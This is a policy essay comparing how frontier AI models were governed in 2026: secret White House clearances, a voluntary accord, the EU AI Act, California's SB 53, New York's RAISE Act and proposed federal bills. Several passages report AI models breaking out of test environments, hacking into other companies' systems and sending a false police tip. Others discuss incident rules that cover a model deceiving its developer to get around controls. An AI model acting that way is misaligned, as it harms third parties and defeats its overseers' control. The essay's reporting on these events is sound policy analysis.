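
In July the government reportedly took control of who gets early access to the strongest cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeats a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would now need explicit government approval. One of the sources said the government would handle approvals through Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for information on software flaws. The June order had mentioned only developers collaborating with the government to select partners. A White House official again replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The evidence is weaker here than for GPT-5.6, where OpenAI confirmed that it had shared its partners' names with officials.

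The order set a 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary.

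The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because Anthropic had let Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable before launch.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

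On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's new term for AI. Trump published the two-page document, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control.

A company should monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor should make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

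None of this involves an official deciding whether a model can be released. The accord deals with a company's conduct as a whole, as entity-based regulation would, but it is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories left open turning the measures into law later.

The accord does cover accidents during training and testing, which a government review in the last month before release could often come too late to prevent. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI had confirmed in the summer that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. Good controls during training and testing might prevent such accidents.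 But the accord has no penalties, and the public has only the companies' word that they are following it.

Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and improperly interacted with government websites. The White House then declared that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the Force warned. VandeHei and Allen (2026) call the statement a striking assertion of federal authority in *Behind the Curtain*.

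The basis for this duty is unclear. The June order does not require anyone to report incidents, and the accord created no new legal requirements. Anthropic had promised in June to report malicious activity, but a model's own mistake is different from an attack by a user, and the other companies had not accepted Lutnick's conditions. The Force may have expected companies to comply because they remembered what happened in June.

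VandeHei and Allen described the federal government on 20 October as "largely hands-off", though a week earlier Conner was still writing of a de facto licensing system. Both descriptions could be right, since officials might leave most matters to the companies and still expect to test the strongest models. The claim of de facto licensing is well supported for June and July by letters, company statements and release dates, but it is much less certain for the months after. There seems to be no comparable public account of how officials handled the models released in October and November, and no sign that the framework had become public by early December. Developers may have waited for approval that autumn or released their models without asking.

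### The administration's security case

Officials argue that the newest models are a matter of national security. In the June order, Trump said that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also creates new security problems, and that the government should work with industry to address them. He rejected "overly burdensome regulation". When the administration restricted Anthropic, it was concerned that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the models. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. A source familiar with the GPT-5.6 talks told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure the company had adequate safeguards.

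On this view, giving trusted partners a model first lets them find and repair flaws in the systems of banks, hospitals and power companies before attackers can use the same model to find them. A head start of even a few weeks could help. Ordinary rulemaking takes months or longer, which is too slow to respond to a jailbreak that can spread in a day. Intelligence agencies may also know of threats that a company can't see. Switching off both models worked because Anthropic held their weights on its own machines.

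It is harder to say whether the danger justified the restrictions. OpenAI reported that in tests, GPT-5.6 found bugs and the building blocks of attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The company admitted that benchmarks can't capture everything people might do with a model. Any comparable findings the administration has are classified.

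David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised a different objection in July, just after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Holding back an American model protects people only until a similar Chinese model is available. This objection weakens the case for long delays more than the case for a few weeks' head start.

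### Critics from the left and the right

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects that Trump took control of model releases without authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June controls may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to make the power to restrict models temporary and to require disclosure, court review, and possibly a congressional override.

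The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes approval regulation in any form, but one of its analysts prefers it to what happened in 2026. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, argues that the FDA at least follows an established process and decides on technical grounds. Under a system set up by Congress, officials would have to publish their reasons, and companies could appeal. In June nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable too dangerous, or what would make it safe enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that even the administration did not know what would satisfy it.

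Londoño concludes that companies which refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic says it spent weeks testing the model with the government. It suggests instead that cooperating gave the company no protection. His praise for the FDA also needs some qualification, given the bribery in its generic-drug office. But the FDA had published standards and deadlines, so inspectors could show which applications were late and who had handled them. Inspectors would have much less to check a decision against under a secret framework.

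Developers also wanted clearer rules. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute. By late June, some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The critics agree that Congress should act, and differ mainly over how far the law should reach. Londoño wants the law to apply only to significant risks, while the Center for American Progress also wants Congress to deal with job losses and the most harmful uses of AI.

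### Proven retaliation and suspected favouritism

In a separate dispute, a federal court has found that the administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its ban on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

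The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found on 27 August that these actions violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and denied Anthropic due process. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions. Officials conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed declaring it essential to national security, and afterwards the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract. The judge concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

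The ruling does not cover the export controls. Anthropic's history with the Pentagon and the contrast with OpenAI make it reasonable to suspect a grudge.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's step | Binding order with threatened penalties | Request |
| Timing | After release | Before release |
| First partners allowed | 26 June | 26 June |
| General release | Fable restored on 1 July | 9 July |

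OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.5, stayed on the market throughout. In the spring, Axios had described it as matching Mythos, the model that caused the first alarm, and Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable. If officials were worried only about those abilities, they should have restricted GPT-5.5 too.

But there are innocent explanations for much of this. Fable was already public when officials heard about the jailbreak, so they could no longer ask for a limited preview. They may have worried about everything Fable could do without its safeguards, which the reported flaws did not necessarily show. They also restricted OpenAI, which had no quarrel like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. OpenAI's model took longer to reach the public after the first partners got access. A government bent on punishing Anthropic would probably not have given back its models in under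 three weeks. The evidence points to hasty and unequal treatment but does not prove a motive.

Favouritism towards a company or customer is so far only a risk. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the White House gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholds it from the Democrats. In the other, the White House holds back a developer when the president's family has invested in its competitor. Either would be hard to detect because nobody publishes the full lists of partners or the reasons for choosing them.

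### How the clearances resemble special charters

In 2026, American officials could refuse to clear a model without pointing to any published standard, just as New York's legislators could refuse a bank charter. The charter process was more open, since anyone could read a charter once it had passed, and historians can still count the petitions that failed. The public learned the wording of Lutnick's first letter because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Classifying the NSA's tests makes sense because a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold, but that doesn't justify keeping the deadlines, the names of the responsible officials, or the grounds for a refusal secret.

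Both systems relied on private negotiation. Bank promoters hired lobbyists and offered shares, while Anthropic and OpenAI sent engineers and executives to meet officials. There is no evidence that any official took a payment, and much of the discussion must have concerned real technical problems. Still, the government could ask for whatever it thought the company would accept. Anthropic's promise about future models came from such a bargain, much as New Jersey got a guaranteed yearly income from the Camden and Amboy railroad.

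A group that failed to get a charter could only petition the legislature again. A developer in 2026 had slightly more recourse because it could challenge a formal order, such as Lutnick's letter, in court, but a request like the one to OpenAI gave it little to challenge. Courts are also slow compared with model releases. The controls on Fable ended before any judge could rule on them. Anthropic waited six months for its ruling against the Pentagon, and in April a court refused to pause the supply-chain label in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

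Neither system offered equal terms. Around 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 while their competitors waited, and a place on the list was valuable because others were excluded, as was a share in one of New York's few banks. But this advantage lasted 13 days, while a bank charter lasted for years, so there was much less to gain by buying a favour. If the strongest cyber models stay permanently limited to approved partners, a place on the list will become more valuable. New developers could also be at a disadvantage, because a start-up whose model crosses the secret threshold would have to negotiate without OpenAI's staff or contacts in Washington.

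A bank could also usually count on its privileges until its charter expired, unless the state had reserved the power to change the terms. The clearances are less secure, because Lutnick can put Anthropic back under export controls whenever he decides that circumstances have changed. This lets the government act quickly if a new danger appears, but it also gives every developer a reason to avoid criticizing officials.

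## Laws any developer can meet in the European Union, California and New York

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to satisfy officials who had no published standard to apply. By contrast, laws in the European Union, California and New York set out duties for every developer above a certain size. None of the three laws requires a developer to apply for permission or hold a licence, so they are looser than general licensing in the strict sense. A developer prepares the required documents, releases its model when it chooses, and answers to the authorities afterwards if it has broken a rule.

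### The European Union's duties and code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A company that offers one in the EU must generally keep technical documentation, explain the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the amount in SB 1047. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model for reasons such as its abilities or number of users. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is safe despite its size, but must supply the evidence.

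The developer of such a model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts consulted developers, academics and campaigners, then filled in the detail in a code of practice. The Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept, and normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the day of release. The developer must always examine four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

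The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not its own new powers over general-purpose models.

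### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, a broader bill. SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer adds later. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

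In California, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. The developer must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who report such a risk to the authorities. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

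A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside testers and guards unreleased weights. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Its report on each new model must include summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. China's rules for public chatbots don't require such a summary.

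The state attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident also breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

The bill was stricter before its late amendments, according to a California Legislature analysis of them. The maximum penalty had been $10 million, and the public would have seen the assessments of internal use. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. But a California State Assembly committee listed Anthropic among its supporters, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it.

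### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The rewrite brought the act close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original identified large developers by computing power and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version lowers those limits to $1 million and $3 million and identifies large developers by California's test of $500 million in revenue.

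The final text, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), also copies most of California's duties. But it gives a developer only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer has good reason to believe one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules that require developers to report or publish more. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls some of these provisions a marked departure from California's.

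New York also requires large developers to register. The section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a current statement and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company renews it every two years.

New York's requirement to file a statement is the closest any of the three laws comes to a licence, but nothing in that section of the law lets the office reject a complete statement because it thinks a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid costs. China's internet regulator turned a filing duty into a licence by adding its own tests. New York's office can decide what information the statement must contain, but it would need much more power than that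 to hold back a model lawfully.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
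| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general and new state office |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 |

New York's frontier AI act covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer can't escape it by incorporating elsewhere. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the California and New York laws.

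### Alder crosses the thresholds

Suppose Alder, the invented developer of Alder-1, decides in December 2026 to train a much larger model. Training starts on 1 February 2027 and uses 3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days. At a steady pace, the model passes the European threshold on the third day and the American one on the thirtieth, but Alder's duties start earlier. Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the European threshold, so it has to do this before training begins. In California and New York, Alder becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

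Alder's revenue was $300 million in 2026 and is $900 million in 2027. It sells in all three places and has signed the EU code.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026: Alder settles its plan | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Nothing | Nothing |
| June 2027: release | Finish tests and risk assessment, send model report, give documentation to customers, publish data summary | Publish short report on the model | Same as California |
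| August 2027: thieves copy the weights, but nobody is hurt | Report within five days | No report required | No report required |
| January 2028: Alder counts as large | No change | Publish and follow framework, send summaries on internal use | Same as California, plus register and pay |

Alder never has to wait for a regulator's approval. If its tests in May 2027 show that the model gives real help with pathogens, the American laws still let it release the model in June, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about the danger. Even in 2028, they would require it only to follow its own framework. The European duty to reduce systemic risks is stronger, though Alder would be the first to judge whether it had done enough.

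The August theft shows a strange gap in the California and New York laws. Both define the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Nobody can get stolen weights back, and a warning that comes after someone has been hurt or killed would be too late to be of much use.

The revenue test also takes effect with a delay. If Alder's sales passed $500 million in August 2027, it would not count as large until January 2028. In 2028 the Commission could fine it up to 3 percent of its $900 million in sales, or $27 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation.

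### Restricting a model after release

The Commission has the strongest powers once a model is on sale. It can demand documents and test the model itself, or appoint experts to do so. If necessary, it can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Like case-by-case approval, this is a decision about a single model, but the developer may sell the model until the Commission acts.

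Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone the power to restrict or withdraw a model. The attorneys general can sue for penalties, and SB 53 lets a court issue orders to protect whistleblowers, but a model that turns out to be dangerous can stay on the market if its developer has followed the rules. Both laws leave other state law in place, so an attorney general might find another basis for asking a court to stop a developer, but this would be slower and less certain than using a power written for the purpose.

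Developers don't apply for approval under these laws, so officials also can't favour one applicant over another. But an attorney general still chooses whom to sue, and a politician in that job could sue an unpopular company and leave its competitor alone. The accused company would at least get a court hearing before it had to pay anything.

### The argument for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their case for entity-based regulation two months before California passed SB 53. They argue that regulating each drug makes sense because what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. But a bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a model that was safe at launch can become dangerous when users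 find a jailbreak or when the developer connects it to new software.

Some dangers also come from a combination of models. Suppose a developer has one model that is very good at working alone but has no secret information about pathogens, and a weaker model that has extensive information about them. Testing each model separately might reveal nothing alarming, even though the two could be dangerous together. A developer might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, none of them near a computing threshold. Rules about individual models would cover neither case, but rules about the developer's conduct could require it to examine both.

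Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject the obvious alternative to a computing threshold, which is to regulate models that have shown a dangerous property. Experts still disagree about how to measure such properties, and developers would have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the model under the law. Discouraging developers from looking would be a serious mistake, because governments rely on them for much of what they know about these risks.

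A rule about models must also define when a changed model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks what that means. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that each company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between. The duty to report would then not depend on whether a changed model counts as new.

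Their example of a trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A company might split its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be easy to notice. SB 53 addresses such splitting by counting affiliates' revenue.

The American laws combine regulation of models with regulation of companies, a mixture Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested as a possible intermediate step. A company becomes subject to these laws by training one large model, but many of the duties concern its conduct as a whole, including its internal governance and security. The White House accord addresses similar matters but has no penalties. The EU's heavier duties are tied more closely to each model.

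Revenue seems a worse trigger than research spending. The billion-dollar spending test would cover a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on training and sells nothing, but California and New York would not count it as a large developer. Investors fund companies that have yet to sell anything, and such a company might be less careful than one with customers to lose. However, a revenue test is easier to check, because companies already report revenue for tax and nobody has to decide which costs count as frontier research.

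Ball and Ramakrishnan admit their approach could fail if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier. They think governments would still need to supervise the leading developers, and also strengthen hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack. They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else.

### Frameworks the developers write themselves

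Both American laws punish a large developer for breaking its own framework, but they let the developer decide what to promise in it. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that measurably helps a novice make a pathogen, and another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release models that tests show give such help, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. This gives companies a reason to promise little. New York requires them to describe their methods "in detail", which may help, but a company could still describe weak safeguards in detail.

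A company can also loosen its framework before a difficult release, but it must then publish the change and its reasons, so customers, journalists and its own staff will know. This requirement has some value because before SB 53 a company could drop a voluntary promise quietly. The legislature found that the major developers had already begun publishing frameworks but that their reporting was uneven.

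Writing the standards centrally carries the risk seen in the Illinois bond rule, and developers know more about their models than any legislature does. The EU code is meant to leave developers some flexibility, but it sets a minimum list of risks and requires outside evaluation in many cases. This seems the better compromise, although signatories still choose how much risk to accept.

### Thresholds that age

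A small but capable model could fall below the computing threshold in any of the three laws, as o1-mini almost certainly would have under SB 1047. As computing gets cheaper, the thresholds will also cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that cost $80 million in 2027 would cost $10 million in 2033. The European threshold will cover such models sooner because it is ten times lower.

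SB 53 resolves some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about how to measure training. It counts later reinforcement learning, which newer models depend on heavily. But it does not resolve their question about training data written by another model, or specify whether to count a training run that failed and had to restart.

The laws also differ in how easily officials can update them. The Commission can change the European threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether a company could know before training that the law would cover it. This requirement is fair to developers, but it favours simple measures, such as computation, over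 better ones that developers can know only after testing.

### Compliance and the first lawsuit

There is little evidence yet on how well these laws work. Most leading Western developers signed the EU code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing shows willingness to cooperate but doesn't show whether a company's tests are good. California's first official summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027 and will be anonymized. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still describes the law's implementation as up to California.

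Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hacking incident at OpenAI that became public in the summer of 2026, an early test of the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, called this a mistake. The gap results from the law's definitions. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model breaks into another company's computers and does less harm than that, the incident is reportable only in special cases, such as when the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Yet officials would want to hear about a break-in even if it did little damage, because it is a warning.

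In mid-November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Since SB 53 does not limit remedies under other laws, the state can bring such a case even if no reporting rule applied. The suit may show whether courts can hold a developer to account for careless testing, but it cannot show that SB 53's duties prevent accidents, because the incidents had already happened.

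California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development with what CBS News calls "speed limits" (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

New York is still hiring for its AI office, which got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the state's attorney general had set up a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A small staff may be enough to receive a handful of registrations and incident reports, but judging whether a frontier developer has followed its own framework will take people who understand the models.

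StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for a stronger version of the act, which would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority over how companies develop models, and possibly limit the companies' computing power. Licensed auditors would address the weakness of frameworks that companies write themselves, at least if the auditors could judge a framework's content as well as the company's compliance with it.

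### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that tried to limit state regulation of AI. States that did not comply risked losing federal money for broadband, according to Government Technology. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it allows California to let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least as strict.

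Only Congress could replace the state laws outright. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A Senate draft in September went further, both in overriding state laws and in regulating AI companies. It would impose a duty of care on them and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would then have one set of rules instead of several, and officials would have the power over individual models that California and New York left out of their laws. Neither draft had become law by early December. Athena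 Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democrats' midterm gains won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard closer.

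## Proposals that combine general rules with model tests

The European Union, California and New York let developers release models without waiting for an official's decision. Several 2026 proposals would impose general duties like theirs and also have officials rule on some individual models. These proposals compete for attention with dozens of other AI bills introduced in Congress by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

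### Jayapal's federal charter

On 1 October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Seattle, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which she has not yet introduced as a bill. The framework would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Jayapal's office, 2026) compares the plan to national bank charters, with added testing like that which the government requires for nuclear materials.

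Every company would accept the same conditions. Its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and its executives would certify its compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. It could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both. Amazon, which is headquartered in Jayapal's district, would probably have to separate its Nova models from its cloud business.

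The plan sets uniform conditions for a charter, as a general incorporation law does, but meeting them would not be enough for the largest companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on smaller companies. A company that can afford to train a frontier model will almost always be worth more than $1 billion, so frontier developers would in effect need special charters. National banks, by contrast, get their charters from the Comptroller of the Currency.

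Massachusetts had a similar mixture after 1829, when the same rules applied to every bank but the legislature still voted on each charter. That worked fairly well because each party feared retaliation and the state earned money from every new bank. Opponents would have more ways to block a charter from Congress. If approval required an ordinary law, both houses would have to pass it, 41 senators could normally prevent a vote, and the president could veto it. President Trump, who ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, could have vetoed Anthropic's charter.

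Companies would need reapproval every ten years, as New York's banks did when their charters expired. If 200 companies were valuable enough to need a charter from Congress, it would have to consider all 200 at the start and then about 20 renewals a year. Congress might put many charters into one bill, but then a few senators could hold up all of them to get a concession from one company. A company whose charter never came to a vote would have no decision to appeal, and a court can't order Congress to pass a law.

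Under the framework, officials would also decide on individual models. A developer would have to show that a high-risk system was safe in an isolated government testing facility, then wait for federal approval to release it. Inspectors could later order the company to shut the system down. Jayapal argues that harm from AI can spread too quickly for fines to prevent it, which is a good reason to test first. In an article for The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she says the plan would ban models with catastrophic risks, including any model that could "facilitate crime". But almost any chatbot could help someone write a fraudulent email, so officials would have to decide how much help is too much. The article doesn't describe any way to appeal their decision.

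The framework also leaves "AI company" undefined, so it is unclear whether a bank that fine-tunes a model for its own staff would need a charter. Jayapal expects her plan to open the market to alternative models. Separating cloud companies from developers could help a start-up rent computers on the same terms as its competitors, but the start-up would still have to pay charter fees, fill the required board seats and, if its value reached $1 billion, get approval from Congress.

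### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated the House draft on overriding state laws in June. They then backed a narrower kind of federal control in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would regulate the development and deployment of frontier models nationwide. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

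Most of the bill consists of general rules. Developers would have to publish model cards (short descriptions of a model and its risks), manage risks under a written framework, report incidents and undergo independent audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that these duties would depend on the developer's size. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, adds that developers in a higher tier would also have to meet the requirements of every tier below it.

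The case-by-case part is an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model, including one that a developer uses only internally, after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarizes the definition of catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

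If this bill had been law when Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, he would have had to explain in writing why Fable 5 might soon cause harm on that scale, but he would not have needed to argue that answering a foreigner's question is an export. A few minor, already known software flaws would hardly have been enough, though Fable's full hacking abilities might have been. The bill also allows a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, so Lutnick could have acted first and completed his reasons later. Since the June controls lasted only 19 days, a provisional order of a few weeks could have had the same effect.

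A company can normally ask a federal court to set aside an agency's final order as arbitrary, and a written finding would give judges something to examine. They would probably still defer to the secretary on the science, as they deferred to the Comptroller over the bank in Hartsville. The export law that Lutnick relied on exempts decisions under it from this kind of review.

The bill would also give officials earlier warnings than California does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. A developer would have to report unauthorized access to its model weights, a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, and any loss of control of a model. The August theft from Alder would therefore count, though it would not have counted under California's or New York's rules because nobody was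 hurt. A model that breaks out of its test environment would probably count too.

The commentary criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. If a model broke into three companies' networks without doing much damage, officials would know about it but might be unable to show an imminent risk of 50 deaths. This limitation comes from the narrowness of the emergency power. A broader power, like the one to block unsafe models in the Senate draft that Stan describes, would let officials act sooner but would also give them more discretion, depending on how the final text defined "unsafe".

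Reporting rules also need clear definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress required companies to report cyber incidents, the United States still has no settled definition of which incidents are reportable. Until officials settle what "loss of control" covers, cautious developers may report every odd test result while careless ones may report almost nothing.

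### Licensed private regulators

The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the checking to independent verifiers, which are private bodies licensed by the government. Developers themselves would not need a license. California's SB 813, in the version that state senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, took a similar approach. The attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself if someone sued over an injury. Certification would be voluntary under SB 813, while the FRONTIER Act would require audits of the developers it covers.

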